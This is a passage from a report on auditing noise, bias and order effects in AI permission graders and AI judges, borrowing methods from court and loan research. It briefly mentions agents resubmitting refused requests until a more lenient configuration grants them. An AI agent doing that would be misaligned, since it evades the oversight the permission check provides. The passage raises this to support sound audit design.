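The remaining 0.167 is pattern noise. B is a full level above the average on requests 1 and 3 and matches it on requests 2 and 4, while C is stricter than average only on requests 1 and 3. Half the noise would therefore remain even if the company made B and C equally strict overall. The company would do better to look at what requests 1 and 3 have in common, since B and C are two levels apart on both.

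For convenience, these numbers treat every step on the scale as equal, though steps in permissions need not be. They also can't measure occasion noise, because each configuration saw each request only once. B might give request 1 a 2 on half its runs and a 1 on the others, in which case its apparent leniency was partly due to chance. Clancy and colleagues had the same problem, since their judges sentenced each offender only once.

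With a few reruns the problem shrinks but does not disappear. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, studied AI judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. They varied the wording of the judge's instructions and the order of the two answers, and ran each combination several times. Even if the wording has no effect, a handful of random verdicts will look somewhat different from one wording to the next. With K wordings, two orders and R runs of each combination, the usual calculation overstates the effect of wording by:

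(K − 1) ÷ (2 × K × R) × the chance that two runs of the same input disagree

Random variation between runs can look like an effect of wording. Doubling the number of runs halves this false effect, and comparing only separate runs with one another removes it on average. In one check, the researchers gave a model identical inputs under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two runs each, the usual calculation gave 0.041 and the corrected one gave −0.005. In another test, the correction reversed which of two models appeared more sensitive to wording.

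### Measuring agreement on an ordered scale

Variances are hard to compare between audits, so researchers often report a measure of agreement instead. The simplest measure is the share of requests that get the same grade. Configurations A and B agree on two of four requests, or 50%. B and C also agree on two of four, but their disagreements are twice as large as those between A and B.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by luck:

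kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what the two graders would reach if each kept their own mix of grades but assigned them to requests at random. For A and B it is 25%, which gives a kappa of 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Weighted kappa also takes the size of each disagreement into account. The most common version uses squared differences:

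weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired grades) ÷ (average squared difference with the grades paired at random)

For A and B this is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. For B and C it is 1 − 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so the measure now separates the two pairs. The auditor can change the weights, and for permissions it would be sensible to count a disagreement between 3 and 4 more heavily than one between 0 and 1.

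The intraclass correlation handles any number of graders at once. It estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from real differences between the requests:

intraclass correlation = variance between requests ÷ (variance between requests + noise variance)

For the three configurations, the usual small-sample estimate is 0.76. A version that ignores level noise gives 0.82. It would suit a competition, where only the ranking matters, but it would be a poor choice for permissions because a configuration that grades everything one level too high could still get a perfect score.

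The intraclass correlation also depends on the test cases. If an auditor uses only borderline requests that deserve a 2 or a 3, the correlation will be low because the requests vary so little, even if the graders are no noisier than before.

Kappa has a similar weakness when nearly all decisions are the same, as when a permission check handles mostly harmless actions. Suppose a check runs twice on 100 actions. Both runs allow the first 98. The first run blocks only action 99, and the second blocks only action 100. The runs agree on 98% of the actions, but the agreement expected by chance is 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01.

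Gwet's AC1 is the usual remedy. It has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. With two possible answers, expected agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of "allow" decisions. This is small when almost all decisions are the same. In the example, it is about 2%, and AC1 is 0.98. A related measure, AC2, adds weights for ordered grades.

In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), AI judges repeatedly checked whether a headline began with an active verb, and their reruns agreed 99.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers, was only 0.523, while AC1 was 0.996. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact.

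An AC1 of 0.98 may be too reassuring for a permission check. In the example with 100 actions, the two runs never agreed on a block. If actions 99 and 100 were the only dangerous ones, a company looking only at the AC1 would miss the disagreement it most needs to know about. An auditor should report how often the reruns agree on the blocked actions alone.

### Rerunning AI judges

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested the common assumption that an AI model will repeat itself exactly if its version stays the same and its temperature is zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Four AI judges on Google's cloud platform each compared the same pairs of answers ten times, choosing one answer or declaring a tie.

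The main measure was the flip rate, the share of run pairs in which the two verdicts differed. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If nine runs give one verdict and the tenth gives the other, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, for a flip rate of 20%. An even split gives 56%.

On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the average flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models are no longer the newest, but the spread in their flip rates suggests that each configuration needs its own test. A new version of a model can change how often verdicts flip as well as the verdicts themselves.

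The averages also hide how unevenly the flips are spread across prompts. In a pilot study with 50 prompts, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of them. On the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed 32% of the time. A company that saw only the overall flip rate of 6.4% couldn't tell that most decisions were steady and a few were close to a coin toss.

Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from cloud servers processing many users' requests together, which can slightly change the arithmetic, but did not test this. Some repeated calls may have received stored answers, which would make the measured rates too low.

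Despite the flips, the ranking Gemini produced was fairly stable, and the same models came out on top in every rerun. A leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts, so many individual flips cancel out. Each permission decision takes effect on its own, so if an agent wrongly gets a 4 and deletes another team's snapshots, being too strict with a different agent doesn't undo the damage.

Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns, which is reasonable for estimating an average over many cases but unreliable for finding rare lapses. If an AI gives a request an unusually high grade one time in ten, an auditor will miss this 59% of the time with five runs, 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. An auditor with a limited number of runs could test each obvious request a few times and save most of the runs for borderline ones.

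*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) includes a test much closer to permission decisions. In Yan's system, people write rules such as "ask me before deleting anything". A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then reads the description of each tool an agent can use and labels the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the tool affects anyone besides the user. The system uses these labels to apply the right rules.

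Yan chose 10 difficult tools and 10 clear ones and had the model label each tool ten times. The clear tools got the same labels every time. Of the difficult tools, five got different action labels from run to run, four got different labels for data sensitivity, and five got different labels for effects on others. Twenty hand-picked tools can't provide a general error rate, but the instability was concentrated in the difficult cases, as in Ayyagari's pilot.

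The model also reported its confidence, and the system asked the user whenever that confidence was below 0.6. Confidence was usually lower for the unstable tools, but for some it was above the threshold. Only 3 of the 120 tools in the full test set had confidence below 0.6, so confidence was a poor substitute for rerunning the difficult cases.

In normal use, the system labels a tool once and stores the result, so an auditor who examined only one installation would find no inconsistency. But if two users connect the same ambiguous tool, one may get the label "delete" and the other "modify", and each will keep that label. To detect this inconsistency, the auditor has to bypass the stored labels, as Yan did.

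### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A grader can give the same answer every time while changing its explanation. Shergadwala tested this by having AI judges check AI-written performance reviews and career statements against a list of yes-or-no questions. Four models judged 320 texts, with 90 runs for each text and temperature set to zero. Average agreement between the verdicts was above 99% for both factual and subjective questions.

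A program compared the reasons by extracting the main evidence from each explanation, such as a number or a quotation, and grouping the explanations whose evidence matched. The score was the share of runs in the largest group. It was 19% when the judges had to decide whether a review had at most 200 words. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times. The score was about 99% when the judges had to find a particular phrase in the text.

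Some subjective questions also scored low. On one, which scored 35%, the judges consistently found a career statement "action-oriented" but cited different words as evidence. That is less worrying than conflicting word counts, such as 185 and 192 for the same text, because two different words can both be good evidence.

This affects how far an auditor can trust logged reasons. Suppose the grading AI always gives the snapshot request a 2, but counts eleven snapshots with no recorded owner in one run and nine in another. The grade looks reliable, but at least one of the counts is wrong, and the grade for a slightly different request might depend on the count. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check. Here, a database query could count the snapshots and give the AI the result.

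### Why a lower temperature is not a cure

Lowering the temperature reduces occasion noise, but it can increase other kinds of noise. When Feng and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0 for the model Qwen3.6-27B, the chance that two runs of the same input disagreed fell from about 35% to 0.6%. But their corrected measure of how much the verdict depended on the wording of the instructions rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

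Suppose, for example, that the odds are 60 to 40 that the model allows an action under one set of instructions, and 60 to 40 that it blocks the action under another. At a high temperature, both versions give mixed answers and look rather similar. At a temperature of zero, each version always gives its more likely answer, so one always allows the action and the other always blocks it. Rerunning either version would suggest that the problem had gone away, when the company had turned occasion noise into pattern noise.

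Taking several votes has a similar limit. If the AI grades a request five times and the company uses the middle grade, occasional odd answers lose most of their influence, but any tendency the five runs share remains. With an even number of votes, the company also needs a rule for ties. In the Qwen experiment, changing only that rule shifted the estimated effect of a lower temperature on accuracy by almost 10 percentage points.

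### Matched pairs

A rerun uses exactly the same text, while a matched pair uses two versions of a case that differ in one feature, so the auditor can see whether that feature changes the decision. If the feature shouldn't matter under the policy, a reliable difference between the two versions' grades is a fault, even if each version gets the same grade on every rerun.

Partridge and Eldridge used this design for ten further cases. They wrote two versions of each report and randomly assigned each judge to one of them. In one case, the defendant had pleaded guilty in one version and lost at trial in the other. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of the features, but this did not noticeably add to their overall disagreement about sentences.

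The design is easier to use with AI. A judge who received both versions of a report would probably notice, so Partridge and Eldridge had to give each version to different judges. A model that keeps no memory between runs can grade both versions, so differences between graders don't affect the comparison.

For the snapshot request, an auditor could change "delete" to "purge", change the agent's name, or describe the clean-up as safety work in one version and routine maintenance in the other. Someone has to decide in advance which features are irrelevant. Word choice should be, though the day of the week might matter. Having people check that both versions ask for the same thing is also worthwhile, since some engineers may take "purge" to mean that no copy will survive.

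Because of occasion noise, comparing one run of each wording provides almost no evidence that the wording affected the grade. If an AI gives the same text a 2 on 70% of runs and a 3 on 30%, two runs will differ 42% of the time. The auditor therefore needs many runs of each version and many different requests. Reporting how many requests changed grade, as well as the average change, also helps. If the word "purge" raises the grade for half the requests and lowers it for the rest, the average change could be zero even though the word affects every decision.

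There is some evidence that AI judges fail tests like this. Ayyagari cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that superficial features of a text could change AI safety evaluators' verdicts when the substance was the same. Another common matched-pair test swaps the order of two answers to look for order effects.

### Consistently wrong

The main limit of these tests is that a grader can pass all of them and still be wrong. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a bathroom scale that always reads exactly four pounds too low, which has a serious bias but no noise.

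Agreement between several configurations is not much better evidence of accuracy, especially if they all use the same underlying model. Suppose the company's engineers set reference grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four requests in the earlier example. The three configurations are then, on average, exactly one level too generous on every request. The mean squared error is 1² + 0.333 = 1.333, and the noise audit would have measured only the 0.333, a quarter of the total.

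Noise and bias can also interact in ways that the equation doesn't show. Suppose the snapshot request deserves a 2. One AI always gives it a 3, and another gives it a 2 half the time and a 4 half the time. Both have a bias of one level. The steady AI has a mean squared error of 1 and the erratic one has 2, even though only the erratic one ever gives the right grade. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that noise can produce a correct answer by luck when there is bias, but say that no organisation would rely on luck. For this request the steady AI is probably the safer choice, because a wrong 4 lets the agent delete the snapshots with no review at all. Where a large mistake does little more harm than a small one, relying on the equation could mean choosing the wrong grader.

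### Objections to the framework

One objection to sentencing experiments is that they are artificial. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that their cards held far less information than a real case, and that more information might have reduced the disagreement. But they cite earlier research in which people making sentencing and parole decisions relied on no more than about five factors. Partridge and Eldridge were more concerned that the judges may have taken less care because nobody would really go to prison. They found about as much disagreement over familiar kinds of crime, and among experienced judges, as in the whole study, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause. The objection is weaker for AI graders because an auditor can replay real requests with exactly the information the AI had at the time.

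Arnold Kling's review of the book for Econlib also criticizes the goal itself, arguing that reducing noise amounts to asking humans to behave more like machines, and that computers will be better at it. Kahneman and colleagues partly agree, since they describe a formula's ability to always return the same output for the same input as a key advantage of algorithms. But they had simple formulas in mind, such as adding up a loan applicant's assets and subtracting the debts. Ayyagari's results show that a language model doesn't automatically share that advantage, so using one in place of a noisy human grader may just replace one source of noise with another.

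Kahneman and colleagues accept that a firm whose staff use judgment should expect some variation, but their measure also can't distinguish a careless grade from a thoughtful one that reflects different priorities. This matters when an audit compares several graders, because some of their disagreement may be legitimate discretion in Hart's sense, but it matters much less when the audit compares reruns of a single AI.

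## What can past records show when no case was decided twice?

A noise audit needs several decisions on the same case, and ordinary records rarely contain them. A court usually hears a claim once, before one judge. A company's log holds a single grade for each request, and no one can get another grade from a model the company has retired. Researchers who study courts have worked with records like these for decades, and their methods also suit AI graders.

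### Judges who draw their cases at random

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, or nearly so. Over a few hundred cases, each judge gets about the same mix of strong and weak claims. If one judge grants 20% of claims and another in the same court grants 60%, the gap must come from the judges rather than their cases.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to asylum, the protection the United States offers to people who fear persecution at home. Its data included about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, who interview many applicants before any judge does. The rates of 5% and 88% in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's asylum example come from this study and are those of two Miami judges ruling on Colombian applicants.

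In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%, with an average of 15%. One officer decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none of them. An officer with an underlying grant rate of 15% would almost never do that by chance.

Differences between cities are weaker evidence than differences within a court or office, where cases are assigned at random. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, but an applicant's address determines which court hears the case. The two courts may therefore have received different kinds of claim, though Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine applicants.

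One of their measures is also easy to misread. They count an officer as an outlier if the officer's grant rate differs from the office average by more than half of that average. An officer who grants 23% of cases is therefore an outlier in an office that averages 15%, but nobody can be an outlier on the generous side in an office that averages 72%, because that would take a grant rate above 108%. For Chinese cases, about 60% of officers were outliers in the office that averaged 15%, against about 7% in an office that averaged 72%, and part of that difference comes from how the measure is defined. Percentage points are safer, and TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* uses them to report a median gap between judges of over 56 points.

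### How much disagreement can two grant rates hide?

Two judges with the same grant rate may still grant different cases. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out how often they could disagree.

Suppose two graders would grant shares p and q of the same requests, and both would grant a share b. One grader alone grants p − b, and the other alone grants q − b, so:

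disagreement = (p − b) + (q − b) = p + q − 2b

An auditor can estimate p and q from the records but not b. There are limits on b, though. It can't be larger than the smaller of p and q, so disagreement is at least |p − q|. It can't be below zero either, and if p + q is more than 1, the two sets of grants must overlap by at least p + q − 1. Therefore:

|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

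With grant rates of 20% and 60%, the graders disagree on at least 40% of requests and at most 80%. With 40% and 40%, the range runs from 0% to 80%:

| Requests both grant, out of 100 | Disagreement | How the graders choose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | They grant the same requests |
| 16 | 48% | Their choices are unrelated |
| 0 | 80% | They never grant the same request |

Equal grant rates don't prove consistency, because two decision-makers can grant equally often and still disagree about which cases to grant. Noise audits use the term "pattern noise" for this kind of disagreement. Comparing grant rates misses it and captures only "level noise", the difference in how lenient decision-makers are on average.

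Fischman checked the bounds on two US Supreme Court justices, who do hear the same cases. Over ten years, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. From those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, compared with about 55% if their votes had been unrelated. The actual disagreement rate was fairly close to the minimum here, but nobody could have known that from the two voting rates.

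For asylum judges, past records give only bounds on the rate of disagreement. Fischman studied 2,593 Chinese asylum cases from the New York immigration court in 2003, where judges' grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. Two judges picked at random would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of cases. Fischman counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals because applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a strict judge. Leaving those cases out would have made the strict judges look more generous. Software agents may also drop a request when they expect a refusal, so an auditor should keep abandoned requests in the count.

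The same records also give a minimum error rate. When two graders disagree about a request that has one right answer, one of them is wrong. Graders who grant 20% and 60% of requests would disagree on at least 40 of every 100, so if every request had one right answer, they would make at least 40 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 20%. An auditor who claims that neither grader is ever wrong has to accept that at least 40% of requests could properly go either way.

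This gives the dispute between Hart and Dworkin a numerical form. Fischman found that if every case before the New York judges had one right answer, as Dworkin thought, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If 20% of the cases had no single right answer, at least 10% of the decisions were still wrong. The judges could have made no errors only if at least 84% of the cases had no single right answer.

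### Narrowing the range

Splitting the records by type of case can greatly narrow the range. Suppose half of all requests are deletions and half are payments, and two configurations each grant 40% of requests overall. One grants 10% of deletions and 70% of payments, and the other does the reverse. Without splitting, the records are consistent with any disagreement rate from 0% to 80%. Within each type, the two grant rates are 10% and 70%, so the configurations must disagree on 60% to 80% of requests. Fischman proves that splitting never makes the range wider.

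But rates from smaller groups vary more by chance. If two graders have a true grant rate of 40% and each decides 100 requests, their observed rates will differ by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. An auditor who takes the observed gap as the minimum disagreement will report a difference in strictness that doesn't exist. Fischman corrects for this with simulated samples, but warns that the correction may be inadequate when samples are small and the true rates are nearly equal.

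A later decision on the same case can help more. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied Canada's Federal Court, where people who have been refused refugee status can ask for a review. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case, and if so, a judge holds a full hearing. The court assigns both judges more or less at random.

Suppose two first-round judges each let through 15% of claimants, but the first judge's claimants win 60% of their later hearings and the second's win 30%. Neither strictness nor caseload explains the difference, so the first judge must be better at recognising strong cases. Norris notes that grant rates alone would not distinguish a judge who picked perfectly from one who granted the same share of cases at random.

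Norris estimates that two equally strict judges would disagree on 13.2% of cases, and that each would reject 57.6% of the claimants the other approved. The second figure is much higher because judges approve few claimants. For example, if two judges each approve 12 claimants in 100 but have only 5 in common, they disagree on 14 of the 100, and each rejects 7 of the other's 12. Norris also estimates that if every claimant got a full hearing, 19.4% of the original refusals would be overturned, instead of 6%.

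These estimates depend on a statistical model of how judges perceive the strength of a case. In another version of *Judicial Errors*, Norris makes fewer assumptions and finds that judges disagree on at least 17% of appeals. The existing method would have given a minimum of about 7%. Judges approve 14% of appeals on average, so two typical judges could disagree on at most 28%.

A company can borrow this design if its AI screens requests and a person makes the final decision. If two configurations forward the same share of requests, the one whose requests the person approves more often is probably the better screener. The person must not know which configuration forwarded a request, and has to review each one properly, because approving every request unread would make both configurations look equally good.

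### Retired models and running ones

Auditors of AI often don't need these bounds. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that an AI system can be applied to past cases, whereas nobody can find out how a loan officer would have decided the same application under different conditions. If both configurations still run, the auditor should give them the same requests and count the disagreements. The auditor should also rerun each configuration on the same requests to separate occasion noise from differences between the configurations.

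In *OSReward* (2026), many AI judges reviewed the same records of agents using computers and decided whether each agent had completed its task. Most judges accepted nearly everything, including failures. A smaller group was strict. One judge recognised 92% of the failures but only 73% of the successes, while the best judges recognised roughly 90% of each. Acceptance rates alone would not have distinguished a judge's strictness from its skill.

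If the company has retired only the older configuration, the auditor can give the newer one the requests that the older one graded, provided the log kept everything the older one received. The log may be incomplete because the company deleted the text for privacy, or because the grader looked up a database whose contents have since changed. The bounds are for these situations and for comparing two configurations that have both been retired.

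Even then, the grant rates must come from comparable requests. If a company replaced one model with another in March, the two models graded work from different months, so a difference in their grant rates could come from the requests. The company can prevent this by randomly routing each new request to either the old or the new configuration for a few weeks before the change. Any reliable difference in grant rates then comes from the configurations. This takes less computation than running both on every request, and the records remain useful after both configurations are retired. Each configuration's decisions also take effect, so the company can compare their consequences.

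The company should randomly assign each task to one configuration and send every retry to the same one. Otherwise an agent refused by one configuration can resubmit the request until it reaches the other.

### The outcome nobody sees

Besides what the graders decided, an auditor may want to know how those decisions turned out, but that information is usually missing for requests the graders refused. If the AI allows an agent to delete forty snapshots, the company will probably find out whether the deletion did any damage, but if the AI refuses, nobody learns what would have happened.

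This is the selective labels problem. In machine learning, a "label" is the known outcome of a case, and here an earlier decision determines which cases get one. D'Amour traces the name to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant will miss the court date only if a judge releases that defendant. Medicine has an older version, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, so a study of those patients can misjudge how accurate a diagnosis is.

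D'Amour ran into the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When an officer had granted a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But there was no repayment record to check for loans that the officer had refused and the AI would have granted.

Past records can leave the false-negative rate very uncertain. Suppose an AI permission check handles 1,000 actions, allows 900 and blocks 100, and nine of the allowed actions cause harm. The log doesn't record whether the blocked actions would have caused harm. If all 100 would have, the check missed 9 of 109 harmful actions, a false-negative rate of 8%. If none would have, it missed all nine harmful actions, and the rate is 100%.

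Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead regulators. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems, but the documents a company files may leave out the people it refused.

Training on such records can make a bad rule permanent. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of applicant. All of those applicants succeed, so each retraining makes the model favour them as strongly as its settings permit. The data never contain outcomes for the other kind, so they cannot correct the rule.

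Even more information is missing when decisions are graded, because the company sees only what happens at the level the AI chose. If a request is granted level 2 and ends well, the person who approved it may have removed a bad file from the list first, so the result is poor evidence about what the agent would have done at level 4.

An outcome is also different from a reference grade. Granting an agent permission to delete unknown snapshots without review could be reckless even if the deletions do no damage because nobody happens to need those snapshots.

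### Ways to recover missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to grant some refused requests at random. Say the AI has refused 1,000 requests to delete temporary files, and the company grants 50 of them by lottery. If two cause trouble, the company can estimate that about 4% of the refusals prevented trouble, though with so few cases anything from 0.5% to 14% is plausible. Granting these requests can do real damage, so this is only sensible where mistakes are easy to undo, and the company can't learn much about payments from results on file deletion.

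A lottery is valuable because nobody's judgment decides which outcomes become visible. Without one, Liu and colleagues can give a precise answer only by assuming that, among cases that look alike on the record, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. This assumption is doubtful for human decision-makers, since a loan officer may have noticed something in the interview and not written it down. An AI grader's inputs can all be recorded, but it may refuse every request of a certain kind, which leaves no similar request with a known outcome.

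Trial runs in isolated environments avoid the damage. The company could restore a copy of its database, let the agent delete the forty snapshots there, and see what breaks. But building a realistic copy takes time and money, and the trial won't show whether a colleague would have needed one of those snapshots the following week.

The company can also have a new configuration grade live requests in parallel, without any effect, while the old one stays in charge. This carries little risk and reveals every disagreement, at the cost of a second model call per request. What it can't reveal is the outcome of requests that the old configuration refused and the new one would grant. D'Amour's account of work by Ben-Michael and colleagues shows how much this matters. If a wrong grant and a wrong refusal count equally, the difference between the two error rates remains uncertain by:

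2 × the share of requests that the old configuration refuses and the new one would grant

If that share is 3%, the range is 6 percentage points wide, however many requests the company logs.

Some missing outcomes can only be estimated. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers cases where earlier treatment decisions kept doctors from observing whether a patient would recover. It evaluates predictions against real outcomes where these exist and against experts' estimates where they don't, and it keeps the two groups separate. A company could likewise ask its engineers what a refused deletion would probably have done, as long as it keeps their guesses separate from observed results.

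### Comparing strict with lenient graders

Random assignment is another remedy, because the company can see the outcomes of requests that a lenient grader grants and a strict one would refuse. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this method with bail judges. For permissions, suppose a lottery assigns 100 requests to a lenient configuration, which grants 90, and another 100 to a strict one, which grants 80. The auditor has a candidate model refuse the 10 it considers riskiest among the lenient configuration's 90 grants, then compares the recorded harm among the remaining 80 with that among the strict configuration's 80. The method can't test whether the candidate would have been right to grant any of the 10 requests that the lenient configuration refused. It also measures only recorded harm, though a bail judge or a permission grader may have other aims.

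For two configurations that are both live, Ben-Michael and colleagues prove something stronger. The auditor can calculate the exact difference in their error rates, apart from sampling error, even though neither error rate is known. Let h be the share of all requests that a configuration grants and that then cause harm, r the share it refuses, and T the share that would cause harm if granted. Of the refusals, T − h were right, so r − (T − h) were wrong. Adding the harmful grants gives:

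error rate = h + r − (T − h) = 2h + r − T

Nobody knows T, but random routing makes it the same for both configurations, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one error rate from the other. Suppose configuration A refuses 10% of requests (r) and makes harmful grants on 1% (h), while B refuses 6% and makes harmful grants on 2%. Then 2h + r is 12% for A and 10% for B, so A's error rate is 2 percentage points higher. If the company thinks a harmful grant is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the formula becomes 11h + r − T. Leaving out T, the totals are 21 for A and 28 for B, so A is the better choice.

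Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the near-random assignment of New York bail judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all defendants, including those the judges detained. A rough equivalent for permissions would be to plot the rate of harm against the share of requests granted. If 1% of grants cause harm under a configuration that grants 70% of requests, 1.5% under one that grants 80%, and 2% under one that grants 90%, extending the straight line gives an estimate of 2.5% for granting everything. The last tenth of requests could easily be much more harmful than the line implies, since even the most lenient configuration refused them.

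### When the assumptions fail

Assignment is often less random than it looks. In the immigration courts, a computer program assigned most new cases, but administrators assigned some by hand. Returning cases usually went back to their earlier judge, and an overloaded judge might receive no new ones. In a company, teams with dangerous jobs may choose the strict configuration, or a backup model may take over only at the busiest hours. Either would make one grader's requests riskier than another's.

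An auditor can check whether recorded features, such as the type of request, are spread evenly across graders. Fischman found weak signs that applicants' nationalities were not spread evenly among the New York judges, which is one reason for studying only Chinese cases. Where the mix differs, statistical adjustment can help correct for recorded differences, but not for unrecorded ones. In testimony on openparliament.ca about Canadian refugee decisions in 2017, a researcher described one decision-maker who granted 19% of claims and another who granted 97%. Country of origin and other factors might explain some of the gap, but huge differences remained after the researcher accounted for them.

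A lenient grader may refuse some requests that a strict one would grant. If one configuration refuses 20% of requests, mainly over deletions, and another refuses 10%, mainly over outside email, they could disagree on as many as 30% of requests. The minimum disagreement, |p − q|, here 10%, is the true figure only if the lenient grader grants everything the strict one would. Norris tested this assumption on the Canadian judges and rejected it. The bounds and the comparison of error rates under random routing hold without it, but the straight-line estimate of harm does not, because moving to a more lenient configuration then changes which kinds of request are granted as well as how many.

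All of these methods also assume that a grader's decision on one request doesn't depend on the others it has handled. Fischman leaves out the influence of earlier rulings for simplicity, but there is evidence that asylum judges respond to their own previous decision.

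## Does the order of cases change what is granted?

Experienced decision-makers other than asylum judges also show order effects. Most of the effects researchers have measured in people are small, though one famous study reported a very large one.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for order effects among US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. They estimated how far a person's previous decision predicts the next one:

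chance of a yes = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the previous decision was a yes, otherwise 0) + controls

The controls cover the merits of the case and how lenient the person usually is. If cases arrive in random order and only their merits matter, b₁ should be zero. It was usually negative, so a yes made a yes on the next case less likely. The table includes some results from slides that Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) presented under the same title.

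| Decision-makers | Decisions compared | Change in the chance of a yes after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | All 150,357 | −0.5 points |
| Asylum judges | Same-day cases of the same type, leaving out very strict and very lenient judges | −3.3 points |
| Loan officers | Flat pay for each approval | −8 points |
| Loan officers | Pay that depended on accuracy | About zero |
| Umpires (yes = strike) | Consecutive pitches | −1.5 points |
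| Umpires (yes = strike) | Consecutive pitches, the current one near the edge of the strike zone | −3.5 points |

NBER's *The Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), a summary for general readers, gives only the larger asylum figure: judges were 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after granting the previous one. Across all the decisions the effect was much smaller. Chen and colleagues estimate the share of decisions that order reverses as:

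2 × size of the effect × a × (1 − a)

Here, a is the overall share of yes decisions. With a grant rate of 29% and an effect of 0.5 points, the order of cases reversed about 0.2% of asylum decisions, or roughly 300. That is far less than the variation between judges, but each reversal could lead to a deportation.

The loan officers reviewed old applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. Under the flat scheme, they earned a fixed sum for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. The order effect almost disappeared when their pay depended on accuracy, and it was weaker when they spent longer on a file. It was much stronger, at about 22 points, among officers on flat pay who approved a moderate share of loans.

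The loan experiment also shows how a test's design can create an apparent order effect. Each session had six loans, and in the balanced sessions exactly four were good. The next loan therefore had a 60% chance of being good after a good loan (three of the other five) and an 80% chance after a bad one (four of the other five). Even an officer who judged every loan perfectly would be 20 points less likely to approve a loan after an approval than after a rejection. Chen and colleagues controlled for the quality of the current loan, which left an effect of about 7 points. An auditor who builds test batches with a fixed number of acceptable requests likewise needs to control for the quality of the current request.

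### Why a yes makes the next yes less likely

Chen and colleagues' preferred explanation for the effect of case order is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that streaks are unlikely to happen by chance. Someone who has just seen a strong asylum claim expects the next one to be weak, and this expectation affects how they judge a borderline case. Consistent with this, asylum judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two refusals.

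They tested several other explanations:

- **Quotas.** Someone with a private limit on approvals should care how many they have used up, not which came last. But even with the share of recent approvals held constant, the latest decision still mattered.
- **Learning.** A newcomer might still be working out how strict to be. These decision-makers were experienced, though, and the rules of baseball define the strike zone for umpires.
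- **Fairness to both teams.** An umpire might make up for a doubtful strike by calling the next pitch a ball. Yet the effect was at least as strong after calls that were obvious and correct.
- **Appearances.** A judge might alternate to avoid looking harsh or soft. This doesn't explain the loan officers, since nobody outside the experiment saw the order of their decisions.

Chen and colleagues could not rule out a sequential contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks weaker because it follows a strong one. If contrast were the cause, a very strong previous case should have had more effect than one that only just succeeded. They found no sign of this, but they could measure the quality of earlier cases only roughly. They also could not change a judge's previous decision while leaving the previous case as it was. With an AI, an auditor can do that by editing the text.

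### The parole boards

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 Israeli parole board rulings made by eight judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then default to refusal because it is easier.

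This reasoning holds only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the start. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order of cases depended on when prisoners' lawyers arrived, and judges chose their breaks without knowing which case came next.

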